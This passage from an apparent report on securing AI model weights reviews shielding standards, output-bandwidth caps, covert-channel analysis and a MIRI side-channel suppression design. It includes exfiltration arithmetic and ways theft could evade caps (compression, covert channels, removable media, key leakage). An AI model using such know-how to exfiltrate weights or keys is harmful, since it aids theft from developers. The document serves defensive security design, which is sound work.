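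This objection is weaker for shielding, because the text of NSA 94-106 is public. The document barred contractors from disclosing its requirements, but the NSA released it in 2000 after someone appealed an earlier refusal. A company can hire a laboratory to measure the shielding of its walls and publish the result in decibels without seeing anything secret. However, it can't easily find out whether that shielding is good enough against a particular intelligence service.

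Secrecy also weakens one of the arguments for building standards. Withholding the exact limits makes attacks harder to plan, but it also keeps the developer's own engineers from finding mistakes. Governments can accept this because they have specialists with security clearances who see both the limits and the building. Most AI companies would need a government partner to provide that expertise, or would have to set their own limits and defend them publicly.

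### Offices and data halls

SCIF rules suit places where people talk, read documents and lock them away, and they cover copiers, telephones and safes in detail. An AI data hall has few people and a lot of machinery, with large power cables and cooling pipes coming through the walls. The rule that wall openings be "kept to a minimum" is useful for an office with one air duct, but it gives little guidance to an engineer who needs dozens of openings to keep the chips running.

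Size makes testing harder too. A hall 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 6 metres high has about 11,800 square metres of wall, floor and ceiling. The NSA's minimum of one test location for every 180 square feet would require about 700 locations. Taking all 13 readings at each one would produce more than 9,000 readings, not counting those for the doors, ducts and filters. The worst reading would set the rating for the entire hall. Data centres also replace equipment often, and each new pipe or cable through the wall could lower that rating.

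NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a US Navy guide specification, covers rooms of less than 50 square metres, but the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) maintains a separate guide for whole shielded facilities, *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007). Shielding a large building is therefore an established kind of project, although this doesn't show that anyone can shield a hall with an AI cluster's power and cooling needs at an acceptable cost.

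Another option is to shield each rack, as Thiergart and colleagues propose for Weight Enclaves. Each enclosure is then small enough to test in the ordinary way, and a factory could build many identical ones. NSA 94-106 already allows tests on a sample enclosure when the contract doesn't require assembly on site. But every rack needs its own openings for power, cooling and data, so a hall with 1,000 racks would have thousands of potential leaks instead of dozens. A sample test also can't detect a door damaged during installation.

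### How the SL5 Standard adapts the SCIF rules

Thiergart and colleagues keep the basic structure of ICD 705 but replace classified information with covered models and secrets, government clearances with the task force's own staff-vetting levels, and the government official who accredits the building with a company security officer. They acknowledge that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and additional rules for AI data centres.

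In several places, the draft is stricter than the original:

| Feature | US government rules | SL5 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio shielding | Where the CTTA directs it | Every Red Zone |
| Windows | Minimise or eliminate | Prohibited unless safety codes require them |
| Entrances | A vestibule where practical, to block the view and muffle sound | Interlocking doors at every entrance, to stop people following others in |
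| Protected cabling | For unencrypted data | For all Weight Enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone, even if encrypted |

Universal shielding is the most important change, because the CTTA no longer starts by judging whether normal emissions are weak enough. This partly answers the objection about deliberate senders. The draft also requires dedicated power conditioning so that an outsider can't learn anything by analysing the power line.

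The acoustic rule doesn't go as far. Thiergart and colleagues require Sound Group 3 or 4 and say that this "prevents eavesdropping through the perimeter". But the government specification sets those ratings for human listeners and excludes deliberate interception with technical equipment. A Red Zone could therefore pass the speech test without anyone having checked whether a microphone outside could pick up sounds from the machines.

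The TEMPEST requirement has a similar mismatch. The draft requires builders to follow TEMPEST/1-92, which, as its title indicates, sets out laboratory tests. The US government has separate guidance for installing equipment and cabling, CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13. CNSSI 7003 cites this guidance, but the draft's reference list omits it. The draft also doesn't name a replacement for the CTTA, whom In Compliance Magazine describes as the person who directs each project on shielding. Without a replacement, a developer's security officer would have to decide how much protection a site needs, probably without access to the threat information that a CTTA uses.

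Some requirements written for offices, such as the alarm rules, fit a data centre poorly. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave. A cluster that trains a model overnight can't be locked in a container, so most AI halls would presumably need the 5-minute response at all times, which could be difficult at a remote site.

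Protected cabling poses a more direct conflict. The draft's detailed rule applies CNSSI 7003 to all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, though an earlier summary mentions only nearby connections. On a fenced campus, a developer could comply by running encrypted traffic through alarmed conduit between buildings. But CNSSI 7003 prohibits protected cabling where nobody controls access, so a developer whose enclave traffic has to cross public land to reach a distant office can't satisfy both documents as written.

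## The case for limiting all data that leaves

A building standard needs a separate rule for each way a signal might get out, such as radio waves, sound or power cables. A standard could instead cap the total data that may leave in a given period. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The developer doesn't need to predict the method, and nobody has to update the standard when researchers discover a new one.

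Limiting all outgoing data suits weights because they are so large. Ryan Greenblatt makes a detailed case for this approach in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He contrasts weights with emails and source code, which can be hidden in ordinary traffic, whereas stealing the weights would require a large share of everything the data centre sends out.

A cap may also be fairly simple to enforce. Greenblatt suggests an outgoing cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights in a useful time, with several independently built devices counting the data passing through it. The limit should hold even if an attacker controls the computers inside. An inspector would need to understand only the cable and the counters, which is much easier than understanding all the software in the building.

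### RAND's caps

RAND proposes a different cap at each of its top three levels. At SL3, the cap applies only to staff who run their own code on the weights in an output-limited environment. RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. Its two examples are a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour and a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher.

These examples are not fully consistent. RAND equates the server's limit with about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is nearly 900. One researcher's quota comes to 12 GB a year, more than 1 per cent of a 1 TB model. If 50 people had accounts, the maximum RAND suggests, they could together take out 600 GB a year. A binding standard would have to state whether its cap applies to a person, a server or the whole company.

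At SL4, the cap covers every continuous connection between a protected setup and the outside world, and hardware has to enforce it. RAND gives 5 per cent of the weights' size per year as an example but says that more research is needed to set the figure properly. Read literally, the limit applies to each protected setup separately. A developer with 20 setups, each holding a copy of the same model, could comply at every one and still let data equal to the full size of the weights leave each year.

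At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network in all forms, including USB devices, hard drives and paper. Transfers should be rare, and several people must approve each one. The storage devices must hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights, and RAND suggests using optical discs.

RAND makes an exception for moving the weights. A full copy may leave inside one of the tamper-resistant devices that RAND wants for production use. These devices could run or fine-tune the model but not output its weights. A developer may also keep all its weights in these devices within an SL4 setup, and then the 50 GB limit doesn't apply. In both cases, security depends on the device staying sealed, because it holds far more than 50 GB.

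### A one-terabyte model

For a 1 TB model, 5 per cent a year is 50 GB. Spread evenly over the year, this gives an average rate of:

50 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 31.6 million seconds ≈ 12,700 bits per second

That is 12.7 kilobits per second (kbit/s), slower than a typical dial-up modem of the mid-1990s. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy the model.

RAND's SL5 figure allows the same 50 GB every month, or about 152 kbit/s, enough to copy the model in 20 months. Taken alone, this cap is 12 times looser than SL4's, but SL5 includes all the SL4 controls. Network connections would therefore still have to meet the 5 per cent limit, and most of the monthly allowance would be available only for approved media and documents. The monthly figure is fixed while the 5 per cent limit grows with the model, so the monthly figure is the stricter of the two for models above 12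 TB.

Both calculations assume that the thief needs the whole terabyte. RAND warns against this assumption, because a copy that stores each weight less precisely can still perform well, and even part of a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume an effective size of a tenth of the stored size or less. At a tenth, the theft would take two years under the 5 per cent limit and two months under the monthly one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that weights could shrink by a factor of 16 to 100, so a tenth may still be too high an estimate. At a factor of 100, the theft would take about ten weeks under the 5 per cent limit and six days under the monthly one.

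A cap should therefore be based on effective size. If that is 0.1 TB, a cap of 5% a year allows 5 GB, or an average of about 1.3 kbit/s. RAND adds that limiting outgoing data may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### The cap in the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues put their cap in control SC-7(10), which they adapted from NIST's catalogue. Under NIST's original, organisations must prevent exfiltration and test for it at intervals they choose. NIST's suggested techniques mostly involve inspecting network traffic, for example for unusual volumes or hidden messages. The SL5 version adds the physical cap on data leaving each Weight Enclave.

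*Prevent Exfiltration*, the control's full text, assumes that covered models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they aren't, the developer needs alternative controls, which the text doesn't specify.

In place of a figure, the draft tells each developer to base the cap on the model's size and the expected attackers, so that theft would take longer than an "acceptable" time. The basic calculation is:

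maximum output per year = effective size of the weights ÷ years of protection needed

A developer that assumes an effective size of 100 GB and wants five years of protection would get a cap of 20 GB a year, or about 5 kbit/s. If it thought the model would be obsolete in one year, it could allow five times as much. Both choices could satisfy the draft as written. An assessor would have to judge whether the assumed size and the years of protection are reasonable, and measuring traffic on the cable wouldn't help with that.

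RAND's caps limit what reaches the outside world, whereas weights that got past this cap would still be inside the air gap, on the wider SL5 Network.

### Whether useful output fits under a cap

RAND reported "heated debate" among its experts about limiting output. Some called it an extremely useful way to prevent theft, with little effect on legitimate use. Others thought it ineffective and impossible to apply without severely harming legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on how much the model writes and who needs to read it.

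A public chatbot is the hardest case. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about the Rinberg paper, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. If the cap limited outgoing data each year to 5 per cent of the size of a 1 TB model, it would allow only 1/7,300 of that traffic. If the cap were high enough to serve all customers, a thief who used all of it could take the weights in about a day.

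In the discussion of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a reader objected that someone would surely notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and the person who replied agreed. A thief can use only the spare capacity the developer keeps for busy periods, plus whatever traffic they can displace without anyone noticing. If that were 1 per cent of the total, the theft would take about 100 days. Even a loose cap can therefore give the developer more time to detect an attack, though it can't guarantee the attack will fail.

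Internal use is easier to fit under a cap, but a tight cap would still restrict it. At 12.7 kbit/s, a link can carry about 400 tokens, or 300 words, of ordinary uncompressed text per second. If 1,000 copies of a model shared the link, each could send roughly one word every three seconds. That might be enough for final results, but not for a continuous report on everything the copies were doing.

Greenblatt thinks developers could reduce the traffic considerably. Users' prompts don't need to travel back out, and rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on computers at the same protected site. Developers could also compress the model's answers using a weaker model whose loss they could accept. Copies of the weaker model on both sides of the boundary would predict the text, so only the information needed to correct the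 predictions would have to cross.

Fabien Roger tested the compression idea for Greenblatt using small language models and compressed text to below 1 bit per token, compared with about 32 bits uncompressed. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits might be possible with further measures, such as training the stronger model to write more predictably.

In Greenblatt's main example, a future 100 TB model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. At 1 bit per token, which Roger's experiment roughly supports, they would take up 100 TB, as much as the model itself. Without compression, they would take up about 3,200 TB.

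Greenblatt doubts that many models would have to write much more than this. He argues that a company expecting to generate far more text than it had used in training would usually do better to spend more on training. He therefore expects the lifetime output of a company's best model to exceed the model's size by no more than a few orders of magnitude. That range still includes output 1,000 times the size of the model, which would rule out a simple cap. He also expects the method to work less well for cheaper models that companies use more heavily.

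In 2024, Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, guessed that there was about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security. He gave about 60 per cent to the weaker claim that restricting and compressing output would be a useful line of defence. He noted that AI companies have the usage data needed to improve these estimates.

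Rinberg and colleagues suggest stricter caps for more capable models. The most capable models would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the text that users see. As with the high-level plans in the SL5 draft, the drawback is that users get the weaker model's work wherever the short answers leave something out.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

At least one developer has adopted such limits. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, describes "preliminary" controls on the bandwidth out of the computing environments that hold its weights. Anthropic says many of its other new security measures follow established practice but calls this one experimental. It gives no figures for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing the weights would take.

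Anthropic reported that setting the limits improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. This benefit didn't depend on the limits being tight. The company also said it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, and that the controls were helping it prepare.

Anthropic aimed for less than SC-7(10) requires. It wanted limits low enough to make it very difficult for attackers to remove the weights before being detected, while Thiergart and colleagues want a cap that works even if nobody detects the theft. The two goals could lead to very different caps. If a developer could count on detecting a theft within a week, a cap of 100 GB a week would be just low enough to protect a model with an effective size of 100 GB. That is about 1,300 kbit/s, roughly 100 times the rate in the one-terabyte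 example.

Anthropic also designed its 2025 measures for different attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state attackers who target the company specifically and insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. Its experience shows that a company serving the public can operate with some limit on outgoing data, but provides little evidence about a cap tight enough for SL5.

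### Keys and documents

The table below shows how long different items would take to leave at three steady rates. The last column uses the average rate that a 5 per cent cap allows for a 1 TB model.

| Item | 1 bit/s | 1 kbit/s | 12.7 kbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, 1 TB | 254,000 years | 254 years | 20 years |
| Weights with an effective size of 100 GB | 25,400 years | 25 years | 2 years |
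| Document, 10 kB (a few pages of plain text) | 22 hours | 80 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Encryption key, 256 bits | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

A cap that delays theft of the weights for 20 years gives no useful protection to the key or the document. An annual allowance of 50 GB is enough to send out 5 million such documents or about 1.6 billion keys. Lowering the cap wouldn't solve this, because a link slow enough to protect a key would be too slow for any practical work.

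The cap makes a stolen key less useful if the encrypted weights can leave only over the capped link. But someone who stole one of the encrypted drives that Thiergart and colleagues allow for larger transfers, and obtained its key, would have the model without using the link at all. Keys therefore need their own protection. At SL4, RAND wants the key that encrypts the weights to be created inside protected hardware and never stored anywhere else.

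### Research ideas

Research ideas have no comparable second part for a thief to take out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ideas lack the "size defense" that weights have. Ideas can also be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

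They drew on the judgement of 20 experts to assess 44 ways of stealing ideas. Most also apply to weights, but the six they added include getting an employee to talk, recruiting a former employee and looking over someone's shoulder. Filming a screen or overhearing a conversation is at most one step towards stealing weights, but it may be enough to steal an idea, without any of the information passing through the capped link. The experts considered the most serious category of threat to be human intelligence, which includes bribery and casual conversation.

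Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing sensitive work so that few people know all of it. At level 2 of their scale for ideas, this is an informal habit of sharing research only with teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and monitoring of information that moves between compartments. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the operating system stops even privileged users in one from reading files in another. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and equipment for each compartment comes through separate suppliers.

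These rules limit what one person can give away, whether by memory, phone or radio signal. They also make research harder, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts broadly agreed that compartments were necessary, but they disagreed more about shielding and soundproofing. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity thought these measures might not be worth the cost, while most from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

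AI tools can undermine compartments too. A coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase might reveal one team's secret to another team without sending data outside the company. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out assistants that run on outside systems, but an internal assistant would still need the same access limits as the person using it.

### Paths that nobody counts

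If only 10 GB leaves, an attacker can't steal more than 10 GB. This is true by definition, but only if the 10 GB includes all the data that leaves. RAND's SL5 limit covers "all forms of communication", but the developer can add up only the transfers it knows about. A standard can cap all outgoing data, which nobody can measure directly, or cap only the data sent over declared connections, which leaves other paths uncontrolled.

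Defenders of caps reply that the cap is only one layer of security. Greenblatt's proposed data centre has thick concrete walls, a metal enclosure to block radio signals and a single entrance where guards search everyone who leaves. Starting at SL4, RAND asks developers to remove speakers, cameras, antennas and wireless modules from protected machines. The SL5 draft combines its cap with shielded racks and monitoring. In each proposal, the cap controls the fast, legitimate connection, and other measures control the other routes by which data could leave.

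This is a good reply for weights if any remaining physical channels are slow. A hidden 1 kbit/s channel would need 25 years to carry even 100 GB. Removable storage is the main exception, because a thief can carry out a terabyte in one trip. The cap therefore depends heavily on searches and rules about media.

The reply is much weaker for keys. Greenblatt thinks developers can limit hidden signals, such as those in the timing of messages, to a "negligible" amount of data compared with the open traffic. But if the open traffic is 12.7 kbit/s, a hidden signal at a thousandth of that rate could carry a 256-bit key in about 20 seconds.

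## The case for specifying covert channels and their capacity

An output cap covers only the connections a developer knows about. A standard could also require the developer to look for hidden paths, called covert channels, and keep them below a stated number of bits per second. The US government tried this for classified computers in the 1980s. Its experience suggests that engineers can find and measure many covert channels, but that choosing an acceptable rate is much harder.

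### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense (1985) graded computer systems for classified work against its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. People with different clearances might share one computer, so the system had to stop a program that handled top-secret files from passing their contents to someone with a lower clearance. A covert channel was any path that let a program get around this rule.

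The Orange Book covers two types of covert channel. A storage channel uses something on the computer that one program can change and another can read, while a timing channel uses changes in how quickly the computer responds. Both run between programs on the same system. The Department of Defense dealt with signals that equipment gives off into the room under TEMPEST, in a separate review of each installation.

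The seven grades ran from D (lowest) to A1 (highest), and only the top three required covert channel analysis. For a B2 grade, the developer had to search thoroughly for storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. B3 extended the search to timing channels, and A1 required formal methods, which analyse a system's design mathematically. The system also had to be able to record events that might indicate use of a known storage channel.

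None of these requirements set a maximum rate. The figures came in a separate guideline:

| Maximum rate of a channel | Guideline |
| --- | --- |
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a system that anyone calls secure |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments |
| Over 0.1 bits per second (one bit in ten seconds) | Administrators should be able to audit its use, wherever possible |

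The Department of Defense chose the figure of 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It thought a system should not be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally put it out. The figure of 1 bit per second was a concession to performance, because slow channels were "deeply ingrained in the system design" and closing them often made the computer slower for everyone. For the same reason, the guideline accepted that some systems would keep channels faster than 1 bit per second, and relied on auditing to catch anyone who used them.

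### Matching the limit to the secret

Gligor (1993) turned the guideline into a procedure in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a government handbook for developers and evaluators. Developers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, slow those they can't eliminate to 1 bit per second or less, make any use of channels above 0.1 bits per second detectable, and ignore channels at or below that rate. But Gligor admitted that the figures were "not justified based on any specific policy" and gave two examples in which they would be badly wrong.

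In one example, a computer holds 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's "high" rate, would leak at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection. An audit would probably catch anyone who used it long enough to take much more, and Gligor considered the channel tolerable.

In the other, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that each last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to ignore under the guideline, would leak a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that each key would expire before it had fully leaked. The limits for the two cases differ by a factor of 5 million.

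The reasoning in the second example gives a simple rule for secrets that expire:

maximum rate = size of the secret ÷ time for which it must stay secret

By this rule, a 256-bit key that a developer replaces every day needs a limit of about 0.003 bits per second. If the developer replaces it once a year, the limit drops to about 0.000008 bits per second. Frequent replacement therefore makes a limit easier to meet, but only if the old key becomes useless once it is replaced. A thief who already has a copy of the encrypted weights can still decrypt it with the old key.

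Gligor also thought the limit should depend on who could receive the leaked data. A system that holds only secret and top-secret material, and can't leak it to anyone cleared below secret, might tolerate 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second. The same rate could be unacceptable if people with much lower clearances used the system. An AI standard could similarly distinguish a channel from a Weight Enclave into the rest of the SL5 Network, which reaches vetted staff on an isolated network, from one that crosses the outer boundary and could reach anyone.

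For these reasons, Gligor wanted the accrediting official to set the limits for each installation after analysing the threats there. The developer was to report how fast each channel could transmit data.

### How well the analysis worked

Gligor instructs analysts to estimate a channel's rate by assuming that the channel has no noise, that no other program is competing for the computer, and that the sender and receiver lose no time coordinating. These deliberately pessimistic assumptions give an upper limit that a real attacker would probably not reach. Gligor also wanted every measurement to be repeatable.

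Estimating capacity seems to have worked fairly well for known channels. Gligor applied two estimation methods to a pair of channels in one operating system. The methods gave 47.6 and 47.3 bits per second for the faster channel, and 0.51 and 0.57 for the slower one. Their estimates could differ much more after developers had added delays to slow a channel down, and Gligor recommended the method that always finds the maximum.

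Defences also worked, but they slowed legitimate work. Making a computer's clocks slightly unreliable for ordinary programs slowed one system by 5 to 6 per cent. Running extra programs to create interference could cut a typical channel's rate by up to about 75 per cent.

Auditing was weaker. An administrator could tell from a log that someone might have used a channel, but not what had leaked, because the sender could encrypt it first. Some uses looked like ordinary activity, and some timing channels were impractical to audit. The Orange Book also required only that a system be able to audit channels, so an administrator could leave the function switched off. Auditing would be even harder across an air gap. In the Orange Book, the sender and receiver were both programs on a computer that the administrator controlled, whereas a receiver outside the building leaves nothing in the developer's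 logs.

Per-channel limits are also weak because several channels may run at once. If a system had 50 channels of 0.9 bits per second each, every channel would meet the guideline of 1 bit per second, but together they could leak up to 45 bits per second. Gligor advised analysts to consider combined rates even though the Orange Book didn't require it.

The handbook excludes channels that only trusted administrators could use, on the grounds that these people have easier ways to steal secrets. An AI developer would have to take insiders more seriously, but a limit on covert channels still does little to stop someone who is allowed to copy the files.

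### Common Criteria

Governments later moved to an international standard for certifying the security of products, the Common Criteria, which at first kept covert channel analysis as a separate subject. Common Criteria (1999) required the analysis only at the top three of its seven assurance levels. The developer had to identify channels, estimate their worst-case capacity and describe how an attacker might best exploit each one. An evaluator then tested part of the analysis. The requirement applied only to products that enforce rules on where information may flow, and it set no thresholds.

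The standard's requirement to search for covert channels reached few ordinary products. It began at level 5, and the standard describes level 4 as the highest that developers could probably afford to add to an existing product line. Level 5 required an informal search, and levels 6 and 7 required a systematic one. The standard also defined an "exhaustive" search, in which the developer must show that its plan covers every possible way of finding channels, but no level required it.

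*Common Criteria Version 3.0 Update*, a 2005 summary of a planned revision, reports that covert channel analysis would no longer be a separate requirement but part of general vulnerability analysis. According to one of its tables, the new analysis would "perhaps" include covert channels. The revision generally aimed to drop work that added little assurance, though the summary doesn't specify whether covert channel analysis was an example. Even before the change, countries had agreed to recognise each other's certificates only up to level 4, so a covert channel analysis accepted in one country was not automatically recognised in another.

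Under the evaluation manual from Common Criteria (2022), evaluators look for weaknesses under broad headings such as bypassing, tampering and monitoring, then judge how much time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need to exploit them. A product can still pass with a weakness that only an attacker more capable than the chosen level could exploit, though the evaluator reports it as residual. Because evaluators measure the attacker's effort, a product could pass without anyone calculating how many bits per second it might leak.

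The catalogue of security functions in Common Criteria (2022) still includes an optional requirement to limit "illicit information flows" to a maximum capacity, with a blank for the figure. Related options require a product to prevent some or all such flows, or to monitor those that exceed a stated capacity. An AI standard could borrow this wording, but it would have to supply the figure.

Some laboratories still analyze covert channels. *Timing Covert Channel Analysis of the VxWorks MILS Embedded Hypervisor* (2021) reports an assessment of a commercial hypervisor, a program that keeps several systems separate on one machine. The researchers worked with a licensed Common Criteria laboratory.

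### NIST's optional control

NIST's catalogue of security controls takes a similar approach in SC-31. An organisation must look for possible covert channels in its system and estimate their maximum bandwidth. It can then add any of three enhancements:

- SC-31(1): test some of the channels to find out which ones an attacker could exploit;
- SC-31(2): reduce the maximum bandwidth to values the organisation chooses;
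- SC-31(3): measure the bandwidth of selected channels in the system's real operating environment.

Only SC-31(2) requires anyone to reduce a leak, and again the limit is left blank, so a company could choose 0.002 bits per second or 2 million and comply either way.

Few companies are likely to get that far. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a reference page on the control, shows that no NIST baseline includes it, whether low, moderate, high, privacy or any of the three for industrial systems.

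SC-31 also has a narrow scope. As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, it lets the organisation select storage channels, timing channels or both, but has no option for signals that leave through the air or along a power cable. PE-19 covers some of these signals but not sound, so a developer could adopt both controls in full and still have no clear duty to check whether malware could use sound to send data out.

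NIST's guidance recommends covert channel analysis for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks, and for those that pass data between security domains. This fits the managed boundary of a Weight Enclave quite well but applies poorly to the outer edge of an air-gapped network, where the remaining channels are mostly physical.

### A channel list or a capacity ceiling

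A standard for AI data centres could use this history in two ways. A *channel list* would name the covert channels a facility must defeat and perhaps set a maximum rate for each. A *capacity ceiling* would limit the total rate at which information could covertly cross a boundary by any means.

The list is easier to follow because an engineer can choose a defence for each entry and an inspector can test it. Disagreements are likely to be about measurements rather than the meaning of the standard. Even an incomplete list would help a company that has never thought about covert channels.

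But a list goes out of date as researchers publish new channels and as the facility changes. Gligor pointed out that altering an operating system's design can remove old channels or create new ones, so a finished analysis describes only the version the analyst examined. A data centre that replaces its servers every few years would have the same problem with hardware. The Common Criteria never required an exhaustive search at any level, even for products whose source code the evaluator could read in full, and a building with thousands of machines from many suppliers is much harder to search.

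A ceiling on capacity avoids some of this. A newly discovered channel counts against the limit without an amendment. Unlike a construction rule, a ceiling also lets a developer choose between more shielding, more noise and better detection. Most importantly, a limit in bits per second can be compared directly with the size of a key or a model, while a decibel rating can't.

### Calculating a ceiling

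*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives a worked example of a ceiling for AI data centres. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and concerns checking compliance with future international agreements on AI. Its "side channels" include the deliberate kind that other authors call covert channels. Inspectors would fit network taps to a data centre's cables to verify, for example, that nobody was running a secret training job. The taps would be useless if the owner could send data around them, so the author asked how tightly a verifier could limit every other path.

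The calculation uses Shannon's capacity formula, also known as the Shannon-Hartley theorem. In MIRI's notation:

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

Here B is the range of frequencies and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A verifier can calculate the ratio that would guarantee an acceptable capacity.

To keep capacity below 1 per cent of B, the logarithm must be less than 0.01, so the signal-to-noise ratio must be less than 2^0.01 − 1, or about 0.007 (−22 dB). To hold a 1 GHz band to 1 kbit/s, capacity must be at most a millionth of B, so the signal must be less than a millionth as strong as the noise (about −62 dB).

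When the signal is this weak, capacity is almost exactly proportional to the ratio, so lowering the ceiling tenfold takes another 10 dB. The table extends MIRI's examples to the limits from the 1980s and 1990s.

| Ceiling over a 1 GHz band | Highest signal-to-noise ratio | Where the ceiling comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million bits per second | −22 dB | MIRI's 1 per cent example |
| 1,000 bits per second | −62 dB | MIRI's 1 kbit/s example |
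| 1 bit per second | −92 dB | The Orange Book's "acceptable" rate |
| 0.002 bits per second | −119 dB | Gligor's limit for a short-lived key |

These ratios apply at the receiver and don't specify how much a wall must attenuate the signal. If a facility had a 100 dB enclosure and no other defence, a sender's signal inside could be 38 dB stronger than the noise outside, or about 6,000 times as strong, and the channel would still stay under 1 kbit/s. To meet Gligor's limit, the signal would have to be 19 dB weaker than that noise before it reached the wall.

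### How MIRI would meet it

MIRI proposes four layers of defence. Inspectors look for hardware that shouldn't be there. Enclosures, filters and physical gaps weaken a sender's signals. Jammers add noise that the facility's owner can't predict. Sensors detect suspicious signals, so a sender who wants to avoid detection has to transmit at low power. Because the verifier controls both the jammers and the sensors, it can subtract its own noise from what the sensors pick up, or briefly pause the jamming to listen.

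Putting these together gives an upper limit on capacity:

C ≤ B × log₂(1 + P × a ÷ J)

P is the most power a sender could use without inspectors or sensors noticing, a is the fraction of the signal that gets past the barriers, and J is the jamming power. The verifier can measure a and set J, but has to estimate P.

The design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight server racks. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures built to the NSA's specification reach 100 dB over part of the radio spectrum, but that matching them around AI racks would be complicated because so much air and so many power and optical cables have to pass through. The design therefore uses a cheaper enclosure and makes up the difference with jamming. An owner might be able to add this equipment to an existing data centre, whereas a developer following the SL5 draft has to plan its shielding before construction.

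MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 per group, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks inside. The estimate, which the author labels "work in progress", assumes mass production for worldwide use. The most uncertain cost is that of the power filters, which manufacturers now mostly build to order by hand.

It also covers only parts, not guards or the most thorough inspections, in which specialists take machines apart and may destroy them. Inspecting ten racks this way could cost $40 million at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million each, more than 250 times the highest estimate for one group's equipment. The author did the research in three weeks and wasn't sure whether the inspector or the cheat would have the advantage in such searches. The author recommends building a prototype and having people attack it before anyone relies on the design.

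### An owner who loses if caught

The low cost depends on tolerating covert channels of a few kbit/s. MIRI would accept that capacity because a secret training run across several groups of machines needs far more. At 5 kbit/s, even copying a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

It also depends on who is cheating. MIRI assumes a "covert adversary", a facility owner who has agreed to monitoring but will exploit any gap where the risk of detection is low. If inspectors catch the owner once, the owner loses. Each extra layer of defence adds another chance of detection, and the verifier can keep the owner unsure how sensitive the monitoring equipment is.

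A developer guarding its own secrets is in the opposite position, because a foreign intelligence service that obtains a key has succeeded even if the developer finds out the next day. The service may expect eventual discovery and deny responsibility. MIRI's author also contrasts the study's scenario with ordinary security, in which one mistake by the defender can let an attacker succeed.

A tolerance of a few kbit/s is therefore too high for protecting secrets. A 5 kbit/s channel could leak a 256-bit key in about a twentieth of a second, and it would exceed Gligor's limit by a factor of 2.5 million. In MIRI's scenario such a leak hardly matters, because the owner already has the keys and gains nothing by leaking them.

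The case is less clear-cut for weights. A 5 kbit/s covert channel can carry about 20 GB a year, the same as the output cap that gives a 100 GB model five years of protection. If a developer allowed both and a thief could use all of each, that protection would last only two and a half years. A standard that sets both an output cap and a ceiling on covert channels should therefore base its estimate of how long the weights are safe on the sum of the two.

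MIRI's formula works well when the receiver is another group of machines in the same data centre, because that group has its own jammer close by. A spy outside the building has no jammer nearby, and the enclosure weakens the jamming on its way out as much as it weakens the signal, so the benefits of shielding and jamming don't simply multiply. Someone adapting the design to protect secrets would need to redo the calculation for a receiver outside the building.

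The work would be easier in some ways for a developer protecting itself, because it chooses its own hardware and wants its inspectors to succeed. MIRI's verifier has to work in a building owned by the party it suspects. The developer could also use the sensors to catch malicious software, although an alarm after a key has been stolen is much less useful than one partway through the theft of a model.

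### Guessing the sender's power

The least reliable part of a capacity ceiling is P, the power a sender could use without anyone noticing. The formula is a law of information theory, but the ceiling it gives is only as reliable as the estimate of P, which depends on how well inspectors can find hidden hardware. MIRI's paper assumes little about the most capable attackers beyond the laws of physics, but it still relies on inspections and sensors to keep P low.

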